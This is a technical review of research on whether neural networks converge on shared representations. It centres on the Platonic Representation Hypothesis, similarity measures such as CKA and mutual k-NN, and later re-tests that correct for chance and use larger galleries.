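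Lan and colleagues ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most. They removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or similar tokens, pairs whose strongest responses had no keyword in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. They then used SVCCA and RSA to compare how the remaining features' directions were arranged, with each row representing a feature instead of an input.

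A middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.70 on SVCCA and 0.195 on RSA. Random pairings of features scored 0.009 on SVCCA and 0.0004 on RSA. A smaller Gemma model and its own fine-tuned version scored 0.84 on SVCCA but only 0.25 on RSA. The RSA score of 0.195 is therefore not far below the score for two versions of one network, although it is much lower than the SVCCA score for the same layers.

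These scores describe only the feature pairs that remained after filtering, usually about 20% of the total. They are evidence that models share some concepts and arrange them similarly. Some mismatches may also come from the autoencoders. When Lan and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same small model with different seeds, the same layers scored only 0.376 on average.

A control experiment compared autoencoders trained on a model with random weights to autoencoders trained on the trained version of that model. The scores were very low, which suggests that the statistics of text alone do not produce the agreement. The control does not test whether shared training produces it. The method requires models that use the same tokens, so most of its comparisons are between closely related models.

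### Molecules and materials

In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, including some that read chemical formulas as text and others that receive the positions of atoms in space. Their main measure was CKNNA, the variant of CKA restricted to near neighbours, with *k* = 25.

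Models that read text and models that receive atomic positions represented small molecules somewhat similarly. The two kinds of input carry nearly the same information for these molecules. The text specifies which atoms are bonded, and the molecules in the dataset are all close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the bonds largely determine the positions.

The evidence for convergence comes from models that predict the energy of a material. Models with lower error on the OMat24 dataset had higher CKNNA with the best-performing model, UMA Medium. Training data could produce much of this trend. UMA Medium was trained on OMat24, and other models trained on it would be expected to make smaller errors on it and to resemble UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on these materials, models with different architectures but the same training data agreed more than models with the same architecture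 but different data.

The trend also appeared among EqV2 models of increasing size trained on the same data. This is better evidence that improvement itself brings models closer to UMA Medium, although it covers only a few models of one design.

On small molecules, Edamadaka and colleagues found a similar trend towards a different leading model. Here they used distance correlation, which compares all pairwise distances, because they considered local neighbourhoods less meaningful on unfamiliar inputs. One family, MACE-OFF, predicted energies well but did not resemble the other strong models. The researchers interpret this as a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and note that the Orb V3 family substantially outperforms MACE-OFF on a broader benchmark. Without such independent evidence in each case, treating capable but dissimilar models as overfitted would make the convergence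 claim impossible to refute.

When the models were tested on larger molecules unlike most of their training data, CKNNA was lower than on familiar materials, but distance correlation and information imbalance indicated greater similarity. Almost all the models performed poorly on these molecules, and they now grouped by architecture instead of training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had fallen back on similar representations that lacked important chemical information, which means that networks' representations can be similar because they all miss the same distinctions.

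## The 2024 claim that vision and language models converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". Agreement between vision models and language models is central to their argument. Two vision models may agree because some photographs already resemble one another as raw pixels, or because both models learned from the same images. Neither explanation works well for a vision model and a language model, since one receives pictures and the other words.

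The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from the shadows that objects cast on a wall. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and networks trained on either are prisoners inferring the objects that cast them.

The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that more capable networks represent the same things in more similar ways, which is the Anna Karenina scenario. The second is that they are all approaching a model of how probable different events in the world are. The first could be true without the second, for instance if networks were converging on the habits of the people who take photographs and write captions.

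Huh and colleagues characterise a representation by its *kernel*, the table of similarities between pairs of inputs. A text model and an image model are aligned if the words for two things, such as "apple" and "orange", are about as similar in the text model as pictures of those things are in the image model.

### Agreement among 78 vision models

In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB). They trained a linear classifier on each model's representation and counted a task as solved if the accuracy was at least 80% of the best that any of the 78 models achieved. They then ran 1,000 photographs of places from the Places-365 dataset through every model, grouped the models by how many tasks they solved, and averaged the mutual *k*-NN scores within each group, with *k* = 10.

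Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. The most competent models formed a tight cluster, while the weak ones differed from each other and from the strong ones.

The choice of models could explain part of this result. Sixty of the 78 were ResNets trained contrastively, which means they learned to tell related pairs of images from unrelated ones. They were trained on dozens of different image collections, many of them synthetic. Another 17 were vision transformers trained by well-known methods, and one was a ResNet with random weights. The models trained on synthetic images probably did worse on VTAB, and they had also learned from different kinds of images. The strong models may therefore agree because they all learned from natural photographs, not because competence itself brings representations together. Ciernik and colleagues later found that the link between accuracy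 and similarity was weak on ImageNet, which is another reason not to generalise from one set of test images.

### Agreement between language and vision models

The second experiment used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Huh and colleagues gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and checked whether images with similar representations had captions with similar representations. If two of the ten images nearest to a photograph of a lighthouse have captions among the ten nearest to the lighthouse's caption, the photograph and its caption score 0.2.

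The 11 language models, by Quanta Magazine's count, came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of five kinds:

- classifiers trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet;
- masked autoencoders;
- DINOv2 models, which learn from images without labels;
- CLIP models, which learn to match images with their captions;
- CLIP models fine-tuned to classify ImageNet images.

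To compute each score, Huh and colleagues averaged the language model's vectors, one per token, over the caption, because using only the last token gave no strong signal. They also clipped extreme activations, which are common in transformers and would otherwise dominate the distances. They did not know at which depth the two models might agree, so they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

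They measured each language model's ability by how well it predicted 4 million tokens of web text. Alignment rose roughly linearly with this ability, and better vision models also tended to align more with language models. CLIP models scored higher than the others, but they had learned from captions, so their scores are weak evidence of independent convergence. Their scores fell after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

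The highest scores were about 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption on average shared between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01, so the agreement was about 16 times chance level and about a sixth of the maximum.

A later experiment makes it unlikely that vision and language models agree before training. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) compared image and text encoders on 1,000 captioned photographs. An untrained text encoder scored 0.010 against a trained image encoder, which is exactly the chance level. The score rose during training, although neither encoder received the other kind of data. By contrast, the early layers of two vision models can agree substantially even when their weights are random.

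Keeping the highest score can distort the trend. Deeper models tend to predict text better, and they also have more layers to compare, so their highest score will be larger by chance. The original scores do not correct for this.

Huh and colleagues also reported that language models more closely aligned with DINOv2 did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. Both alignment and test scores tend to rise as language models improve, so the correlation doesn't show that a more vision-like representation helps a model reason.

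### Longer captions and higher scores

If language and vision models agree because their inputs describe the same scene, more informative descriptions should increase that agreement. Huh and colleagues tested this with the Densely Captioned Images dataset, a set of photographs with unusually detailed descriptions. They had a language model summarise each description at several lengths, then compared the representations of these summaries with those of the images. The average alignment score rose with summary length.

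This is the closest they come to varying the information that two networks' inputs share, and the result goes in the direction the hypothesis predicts. The result resembles Tjandrasuwita and colleagues' finding that scores fell as they corrupted captions and images. But a longer caption also gives a language model more words to average over, which could make its representation less sensitive to wording. A control that lengthened captions without adding visual detail could have separated the two explanations.

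### Why they measured nearest neighbours

Huh and colleagues had first tried CKA, which showed only "a very weak trend of alignment between models", even among models of the same modality. They attributed this to CKA's strictness, since it also measures whether models agree on how similar unrelated inputs are. They saw little reason to care about exact agreement on such pairs, for example an orange and Bill Gates.

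To connect the two measures, they defined *centered kernel nearest-neighbor alignment* (CKNNA). Let *K̄ᵢⱼ* and *L̄ᵢⱼ* be the centred similarities of inputs *i* and *j* in the two models. Linear CKA multiplies them for every pair of inputs and adds the results. CKNNA includes a pair only if *j* is among the *k* nearest neighbours of *i* in both models:

$$A_k(K,L)=\sum_{i\neq j}\alpha_{ij}\,\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij},\qquad
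\text{CKNNA}=\frac{A_k(K,L)}{\sqrt{A_k(K,K)\,A_k(L,L)}},$$

where *αᵢⱼ* is 1 for the pairs that count and 0 for the rest. When *k* is large enough to include every other input, all pairs count and CKNNA becomes CKA, apart from the terms that compare an input with itself. Replacing each product *K̄ᵢⱼL̄ᵢⱼ* with 1 turns the sum into a count of common neighbours, which is mutual *k*-NN before division by *nk*. CKNNA therefore keeps some information about how similar the neighbours are, and mutual *k*-NN discards it.

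When Huh and colleagues lowered *k* from about 1,000, where CKNNA matches CKA, alignment rose more clearly and more consistently across vision models as language-modelling ability increased. Their graph shows the change in alignment relative to the smallest model, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so it compares how clear the trend is at each *k*, not how much the models agree.

They also compared eight measures. Most of them ranked pairs of vision models in much the same order, but in the experiment with the most novel result, which compared language and vision models, the trend depended on the measure and on how the vision model had been trained.

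It is reasonable to be suspicious when researchers find a weak trend with one measure and then adopt another that shows a stronger one. The same 1,024 captioned images were used to explore the measures and to report the result, so the clearest trend might partly result from choosing the measure that showed it. Fixing the measure first and then testing it on new image-caption pairs would have been more convincing.

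There are also good reasons to distrust CKA here. Davari and colleagues showed that a few outliers can dominate it and that a low score doesn't mean two networks lack common information. Huh and colleagues disclosed the weak result, explained their choice and showed what happened between the two extremes. Nearest neighbours are a sensible measure of whether models represent the same things as most alike.

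A claim about neighbours is narrower than the claim in the 2024 paper's abstract that larger vision and language models "measure distance between datapoints in a more and more alike way". The chosen measure suits the narrower claim, but it weakens the case for a common kernel. This distinction is central to later re-tests, including *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which corrects for chance, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which separates neighbour relations from distances.

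### From co-occurrence to a common kernel

The theoretical part of the paper tries to show what networks might be converging to. It describes an idealized world of discrete events in sequence. Each event *z* has exactly one image *x* and one text *y*, and either one identifies the event, so each observation is *bijective*.

A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations from one modality. Positive pairs occurred close together in time, within some fixed window, and negative pairs are two observations drawn independently. The learner must tell which kind of pair it has received. Let *P(a,b)* be the probability that a positive pair consists of *a* and *b*, let *P(a)* and *P(b)* be their overall frequencies, and let *q* be the share of pairs that are positive. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that a pair is positive are

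$$\log\frac{q\,P(a,b)}{(1-q)\,P(a)P(b)}
=\underbrace{\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}}_{\text{PMI}(a,b)}+\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The first term is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of *a* and *b*. It is positive when they occur together more often than chance and negative when they occur together less often. Suppose red and orange each make up 10% of pixels, and 3% of neighbouring pairs are red followed by orange. Chance would give 1%, so their PMI is ln 3, about 1.1 nats.

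If the learner scores a pair by the inner product of its two representations, *f(a)* and *f(b)*, then the best possible scores satisfy

$$\langle f_X(x_a),f_X(x_b)\rangle=\text{PMI}(x_a,x_b)+c_X,$$

where *c*_X is a constant. Huh and colleagues show that the two standard contrastive objectives lead to this result, up to a change of scale in one of them.

The last step uses the bijection. Since each event has exactly one image and one text, two images occur together exactly as often as the two events behind them, and so do the two texts. PMI depends only on these frequencies, so it is the same in all three cases:

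$$\langle f_X(x_a),f_X(x_b)\rangle-c_X=\text{PMI}(z_a,z_b)=\langle f_Y(y_a),f_Y(y_b)\rangle-c_Y.$$

An ideal image model and an ideal text model would therefore have the same kernel, apart from a constant, even though neither had received the other's data.

The derivation needs one further condition, because inner products cannot reproduce every possible table of numbers. A table of inner products has no negative eigenvalues, and a table of PMI values might have some even after one adds a constant. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists if the PMI values of different events are all negative or zero and lie within a narrow range *δ*, and if each event occurs with itself often enough:

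$$\frac{P(z_i\mid z_i)}{P(z_i)}\ge e^{N\delta}\rho_{\min}.$$

Here *N* is the number of events and log *ρ*_min is the lowest PMI between two different events. The condition is very restrictive. Red and orange in the example violate it because they occur together more often than chance. With 20 equally common events and a range of half a nat, it can hold only if different events almost never occur together. Huh and colleagues call the condition "somewhat strict" and note that it is sufficient but not necessary, and that networks could converge without representing PMI exactly.

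### What the mutual information is between

In this theory, PMI relates two observations that occur near each other in the same modality, such as red and orange pixels. Averaging it over all positive pairs gives the mutual information (MI) between neighbouring observations. Neither quantity is the MI between an image model and a language model.

The theory makes a prediction about geometry. Measuring the MI between the two models would not test it, because in the idealized world MI is at its maximum for any two deterministic encoders that keep the events distinct.

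The two main experiments measured neither kind of information. Huh and colleagues did not estimate how often the contents of their Wikipedia images occur together, or check whether any model's inner products matched such an estimate. In addition, most of the models learned in other ways: language models learned to predict the next token, classifiers to predict labels, and masked autoencoders to reconstruct hidden parts of images.

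The theory also gives no reason to prefer mutual *k*-NN to CKA. Centring removes the constants *c*_X and *c*_Y, so two ideal learners would have a CKA of exactly 1. Real networks might approximate this kernel well for close neighbours and badly for distant ones, but that would need a separate argument.

Balestriero and LeCun proved a newer theorem for *joint-embedding predictive architectures* (JEPAs), networks that learn to give the two inputs in a training pair matching representations. JEPAs trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation if each modality identifies the state of the world, the modalities' training pairs connect the same states in the same proportions, and the best solution is unique up to rotation. They acknowledge that the model assumes every observation determines its state, while a caption describes only part of a photograph.

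Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, showed that the uniqueness condition can fail in what seems the best case, when both inputs in every pair show exactly the same state. Any feature that depends only on the state is then the same for both inputs, so the training objective doesn't favor one such feature over another. With 60 states and 8-dimensional representations, the equally good solutions form a 436-dimensional family, and only 28 of those dimensions come from rotating a solution. Two networks could therefore both be optimal and have nothing in common. Pairs that connect different but related states can restore uniqueness, so the objection doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows how much uniqueness depends on the choice of pairs.

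### The colour study

Huh and colleagues did measure PMI in a small study of colour. They sampled pixel colours from CIFAR-10 photographs, counted how often each pair of colours occurred within four pixels of each other, and computed the PMI from these counts. They then arranged the colours in three dimensions, placing pairs with a high PMI close together. For language, they put each of 20 colour words into three simple sentences and ran the sentences through two text models, one trained contrastively and the other trained to predict missing words. They arranged the words by the distances between each model's representations of the sentences.

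"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that its arrangements of colours, once rotated and rescaled, all roughly matched CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances reflect how different colours look to people. The text models had never received an image, although the people who wrote their training data had seen colours. Abdou and colleagues had already found this kind of match in language models and reported that it was closer in larger models.

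The study supports the idea that co-occurrence in images and in text can lead to similar structure, but colour is an easy case. Colours fit into three dimensions, and similar colours are bound to occur together because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface. For most concepts in a caption, such as "lighthouse" or "election", co-occurrence frequencies are much harder to define, and harder still to compare across modalities. The image half of the study also computed PMI directly from pixels, without a trained network, so it did not test whether vision models learn PMI.

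### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks might converge as they grow, which they present as hypotheses.

The *multitask scaling hypothesis* is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to separate cats from cars could rely on fur, wheels or background, but one that must also estimate distances, identify materials and count objects has fewer options. Each additional training example or task rules out more representations. Predicting the next token in varied text involves many tasks at once, so language models should be particularly constrained.

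Tasks directly constrain only a network's outputs. Two networks can compute the same function while their CKA is close to zero, as in Yamins and Nayebi's example of duplicated features. Something besides the task must explain why networks that behave alike also arrange their inputs similarly.

The *capacity hypothesis* is that larger models are more likely to find the best representation for their objective. Two small models may reach different approximations of the optimum, while two large ones can both reach the optimum itself. This argument assumes that different objectives have similar optima and that an optimum fixes the geometry of the representation. Next-token prediction alone does not fix the geometry. Balestriero and LeCun show that its best solutions determine a text's representation at most up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can change which texts are nearest neighbours,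 so two perfect language models could still have a low mutual *k*-NN score.

The *simplicity bias hypothesis* could fill this gap. A larger network has more ways to fit the same data, which on its own would make convergence less likely. But deep networks seem to favour simple solutions even without explicit pressure, and Huh and colleagues propose that this bias grows with size. If so, large networks would arrive at the same simple solution. What counts as simple can depend on the architecture, though, so two different architectures might find different simple solutions.

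The two experiments cannot separate these causes, because more capable models usually have more parameters and more training data. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) looked for dimensions of object similarity that recur across 162 vision models. Differences in architecture, objective, training data, size and performance did not explain which dimensions were universal. The universal dimensions were easier to interpret and depended more on the concepts in an image. These results fit poorly with the idea that size or competence drives convergence, at least within vision. However, a dimension can recur across models without their whole kernels becoming more alike.

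On the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, Balestriero and LeCun obtained a score of 0.154 between DINOv2 and the language model Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 0.184. It had learned from descriptions of 940 million web images, pairing different descriptions of the same image. An image captioning model had written some of them, so the text probably contained more visual detail than ordinary web pages do. That extra detail can't fully explain the JEPA's higher score, because next-token prediction on the same texts reached only 0.111 after 900 million training samples, and the JEPA nearly matched that with 21.6 million. The score therefore seems to depend at least as much on which inputs a network learns to treat as equivalent as on the network's size.

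### Lossy observations and the meaning of 0.16

Huh and colleagues recognise that real observations are not bijective. For example, text cannot fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, nor can an image convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The proof also fails if one event can produce several different captions, and people can caption any photograph in several ways.

They therefore suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge fully only when their inputs carry enough information and the networks have enough capacity. Otherwise, the mutual information between the two input signals, together with each model's capacity, would limit their alignment. This is where their argument involves shared information in the ordinary sense. The experiment with longer captions is a preliminary test of this weaker version.

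The cap is difficult to quantify. If every caption and every image in the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs is distinct, the MI within that sample is 10 bits, the maximum possible. The relevant MI is over all the images and captions that might have occurred, and no one has estimated it. Even with that estimate, no formula converts it into a maximum mutual *k*-NN score.

The dataset also makes agreement easier than it would be in general. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that the test treats images and captions as if they matched one to one, although many captions would suit a given photograph and many photographs a given caption. They also note that later papers usually cite the broad hypothesis without mentioning these conditions.

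Huh and colleagues list other exceptions. They had not seen the same convergence in robotics, where data are scarcer. A system built for one narrow purpose might do best with shortcuts that have little to do with the wider world. Researchers may also build similar models because they share tastes and hardware and because many want AI to think like people, which would partly explain the convergence.

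"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" leaves open whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. For comparison, Balestriero and LeCun obtained a score of 0.144 on 1,000 video clips between two vision models, DINOv2 and a small image model trained on only 7,000 clips. A score around 0.16 may therefore be about what a strong and a weak model of the same modality would get. However, the clips were a different test set, and a low score between two vision models is not evidence that either shares its abstractions with a language model.

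### How others received the claim

Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that "half the community says this is obvious" and the other half thinks it is obviously wrong. Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the four authors, is sceptical. He objected that the Wikipedia images and captions contained very similar information by design, whereas people visit art museums because a catalogue cannot replace the paintings. Christopher Wolfram, who studies similarity between language models, questioned whether results from one dataset would hold on stranger ones. Isola replied that scientists look for what is universal, so cases of agreement explain more than cases of disagreement. This is a reasonable basis for choosing what to study, but it is not evidence of how common agreement is.

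Some researchers now treat convergence as established. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence as "already overwhelming", though it treats what models are converging towards as an open question. Trask's *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (November 2026) relies on newer work, *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which one language model could use another's representations after a rotation and a rescaling. That result is stronger evidence of compatibility than a similarity score, but it compares language models with one another, so it does not test the claim about vision and language. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests language and vision models together and reports that directions affecting their outputs approximately match after a rotation. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry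 of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents the translation of text representations without paired examples as an application of the hypothesis.

Other critics accept that the models agree but dispute the Platonic interpretation. *Reality and Practice* points out that the theory's endpoint is a statistic about which observations occur together, so the mathematics does not include an ideal reality behind them. It proposes instead that images and text agree because human practices connect them. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies an asymmetric neighbour measure to 58 models of three modalities and concludes that the other two modalities converge towards language. On either view, more agreement between photographs and captions would reveal something about how people describe the world, but not necessarily about the world apart from people.

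Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a more basic objection from the philosophy of mind. If a state inside a network becomes active for dogs, but also for horses in poor light, its correlation with dogs doesn't show whether it represents dogs or the wider category of things that look like dogs. Matching kernels across two networks don't show this either, because both networks may make the same mistake. Landau and Keren argue that one must also examine how the rest of the network uses the state. This is close to the requirement that an abstraction counts as shared only if both systems use it.

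In AI alignment, Wentworth and Lorell cite the hypothesis as evidence for natural abstractions. If capable systems arrive at the same model of reality as people, researchers could hope to find familiar concepts inside an AI, perhaps including human values. *an ontology of representations limits of universality* questions this inference because every dataset comes from human instruments and reflects human choices about what to record. Models may therefore converge on the world as people measure it. Combining more datasets would broaden that picture, but it would still come from human measurement.

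*Convergent abstraction hypothesis* calls the Platonic hypothesis the "academic relative" of natural abstractions and argues that a weaker claim, convergent abstraction, explains most of the evidence for either equally well. The vision and language experiment does not favour the stronger claim, because both kinds of model were large networks, mostly transformers, and people had taken or chosen the photographs and written the captions. An overlap of one or two neighbours in ten also does not test the conditions for a natural latent. Testing them would require identifying a particular variable in each model and checking it for mediation and redundancy.

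## Re-tests with chance baselines, larger galleries and separate scores for neighbours and distances

In 2026, three groups re-tested the 2024 vision and language experiment, mostly with the same images and models. Gröger et al. corrected the scores for chance. Koepke et al. searched for neighbours among up to 15 million items. You et al. gave separate scores to agreement about which inputs are close and agreement about how close they are. The groups disagree about what vision and language models have in common. Shi, Han et al. later examined all three sets of results in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026).

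### What unrelated representations score

Two representations with nothing in common still get a positive linear CKA on a finite set of inputs. Suppose each has *d* independent units with a variance of 1. The true covariance between a unit in one network and a unit in the other is zero, but the covariance measured on *n* inputs has an expected square of about 1/*n*. CKA's numerator adds these squares over all *d*² pairs of units, which gives about *d*²/*n*. The denominator is the same kind of sum within each network. There the units' own variances contribute *d*, and chance covariances between different units contribute another *d*²/*n*. The chance score is therefore

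$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{d^2/n}{d+d^2/n}=\frac{d/n}{1+d/n}.$$

It is 0.5 when there are as many units as inputs and 0.8 when there are four times as many. In the 2024 experiment, *d*/*n* ranged from 0.19 to 8.

CKA is also inflated when the networks really are related. If their CKA over unlimited inputs is *c*, the same calculation gives a measured value of (*c* + *d*/*n*)/(1 + *d*/*n*). For a true CKA of 0.25, the measured value is 0.63 when *d* = *n* and 0.85 when *d* = 4*n*. Gröger and colleagues prove that in this setting the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers widen, whatever the true value.

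Real layers do not spread their variance evenly, so their width alone does not determine the chance score. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA over all ways of shuffling the inputs of one network:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{D_XD_Y}}{n-1},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the *λᵢ* are the variances of a layer's principal components on those inputs and *D* is its effective number of dimensions. For example, one DINOv2 model has 768 units and one OpenLLaMA model has 3,200. With evenly spread variance, their chance CKA on 1,024 inputs would be about 0.57. With effective dimensions of 20 and 50, it would be 0.03.

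The chance score of mutual *k*-NN is *k*/(*n* − 1), which does not depend on width. If two representations are unrelated, an input's *k* neighbours in one are effectively a random selection from the other *n* − 1 inputs, so each has a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of also being a neighbour in the second. For *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, the chance score is 0.0098.

Debiased CKA removes most of the problem by leaving out each input's comparison with itself. Shi and colleagues prove that its average over shufflings is exactly zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs.

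### Searching for the best pair of layers

The 2024 experiment reported the highest score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. A 12-layer model and a 32-layer model have 384 pairs, while a 40-layer model and an 80-layer model have 3,200. If chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would be about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean in the smaller search and 3.6 in the larger one. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real difference should be smaller. Gröger and colleagues prove, without assuming independence, that the inflation from reporting the highest score grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs.

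This effect is tiny for mutual *k*-NN. If the overlaps of different inputs are treated as independent, the chance score has a standard deviation of about 0.001. The best of 3,200 unrelated pairs would then score about 0.013, barely more than the best of 384, and both are far below the highest scores of 2024, about 0.16. The layer search therefore cannot explain much of the upward trend in neighbour overlap.

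CKA is more vulnerable because different pairs of layers have different chance scores, and the search tends to select pairs whose chance scores are high. When Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers, the highest CKA rose with the number of layers.

### Calibration by shuffling

To correct for width and depth together, Gröger and colleagues compare each score with scores from deliberately mismatched inputs:

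1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score, *s*.
2. Shuffle the rows of one model's matrices, using the same order for all its layers, so that each caption belongs to a random image. Recompute the whole grid and keep its highest score. Repeat this a few hundred times.
3. Pool *s* with the shuffled scores and take the 95th percentile as the threshold, *τ*.
4. Rescale the real score, where 1 is the highest possible value:

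$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Rescaling turns a raw CKA of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.60 into 0.25, and a raw neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.013 into 0.15. It works almost perfectly in the idealised example above, where using the average chance score as the threshold turns both 0.63 and 0.85 back into 0.25. The order of the steps matters because calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result still inflated the score in the simulations.

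Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs formed from 12 language models and 17 vision models, using the original captioned images. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (DINOv2 models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
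| Mutual *k*-NN, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual *k*-NN, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, *k* = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

They concluded that networks converge on "shared local neighborhood relationships" rather than a common global geometry, and called this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*. They present it as a refinement, since two models with the same geometry would also have the same neighbours.

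These correlations describe only how agreement changes with capability. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and mutual *k*-NN, most of them with a *p*-value of about 0.002, the lowest that 500 shufflings allow. Vision and language models therefore agree to some extent in their global geometry. The evidence that this agreement grows with capability weakened, though a correlation of 0.45 remained for linear CKA.

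### Whether calibration removes a real trend

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself can erase a CKA trend. The pair of layers with the highest chance score tends to set the threshold, and it may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose a small model's best pair of layers scores 0.40, and the highest chance score anywhere in its grid is 0.10. Calibration lowers the model's score to 0.33. A larger model's best pair scores 0.45, but a different pair, in layers with many effective dimensions, has a chance score of 0.30. Calibration lowers the larger model's score to 0.21. The larger model now looks less aligned, even if its best pair has a low chance score.

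Shi and colleagues measured the effect in four language-model families by correlating the highest CKA with model size.

| Family | Correlation with size before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, either at mid depth or at the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. Whether vision and language models converge in global geometry is therefore still open.

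The case for a real CKA trend is not strong either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for a significant result. Shi and colleagues predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but this also reversed it. Preprocessing had an even larger effect. The 2024 protocol clips extreme activations before scaling each vector to unit length. At mid depth in BLOOMZ, after subtraction of the chance average, the trends with clipping were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual *k*-NN. Without clipping they were −1.00 and −0.92, so even the neighbour trend, which had survived calibration, reversed.

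The two groups also disagree about debiased CKA. Its chance average is already zero, so calibration should barely change it. Shi and colleagues found that calibration moved the trends by 0.06 or less, but in Gröger and colleagues' results the trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Gröger and colleagues measured the trend across all pairs, while Shi and colleagues measured it within families, which may account for some of the difference.

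A more basic difficulty is that correcting the zero point of a score does not make the rest of the scale accurate. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists when researchers sample both inputs and neurons. They study a related distance that does have one. The squared *centered kernel distance* (CKD) is the average squared difference between two networks' centred similarities over pairs of inputs:

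$$\text{CKD}^2=\mathbb{E}_{u,u'}\left[\left(\bar k(u,u')-\bar h(u,u')\right)^2\right].$$

The variance of the estimate is at most proportional to CKD²·*ε* + *ε*², where *ε* = 1/*M* + 1/*N*ₓ + 1/*N*ᵧ for *M* inputs and *N*ₓ and *N*ᵧ neurons. The rate does not depend on the dimension of the inputs. CKD is easier to estimate than mutual information because it only compares two tables of similarities, but this means that it, like CKA, misses information that a network arranges differently. It also depends on the overall scale of the activations, which does not affect CKA.

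### Larger galleries

Mutual *k*-NN depends on the *gallery*, the set of inputs searched for neighbours. With only 1,024 Wikipedia images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another vehicle because nothing closer is available, and the captions may agree for the same reason. In a gallery of millions, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make of car for a language model, so the neighbours no longer match even though both are reasonable.

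Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the gallery to a million Wikipedia pairs and then to 15 million pairs from the LAION collection. Overlap between a DINOv2 model and an OpenLLaMA model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at *k* = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at *k* = 1. Most of the matches that remained in the large galleries were near-duplicates that their filtering had missed.

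Having more candidates does not inevitably cause this fall. As the gallery grew, overlaps for same-modality pairs at *k* = 1 stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. These comparisons favour high overlap, because models in one family learn from much the same data in much the same way. But overlap between DINOv2 and CLIP vision models, which are trained differently, also fell far less than overlap between vision and language models.

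Shi and colleagues found the same order on a different image collection, with galleries of 256 to 16,384 items. Doubling the gallery size halves the overlap expected by chance. Each doubling reduced the measured overlap at *k* = 10 by about a third for pairs of a vision model and a language model, by 14% for pairs of vision models and by less than 1% for copies of a Pythia model with different seeds.

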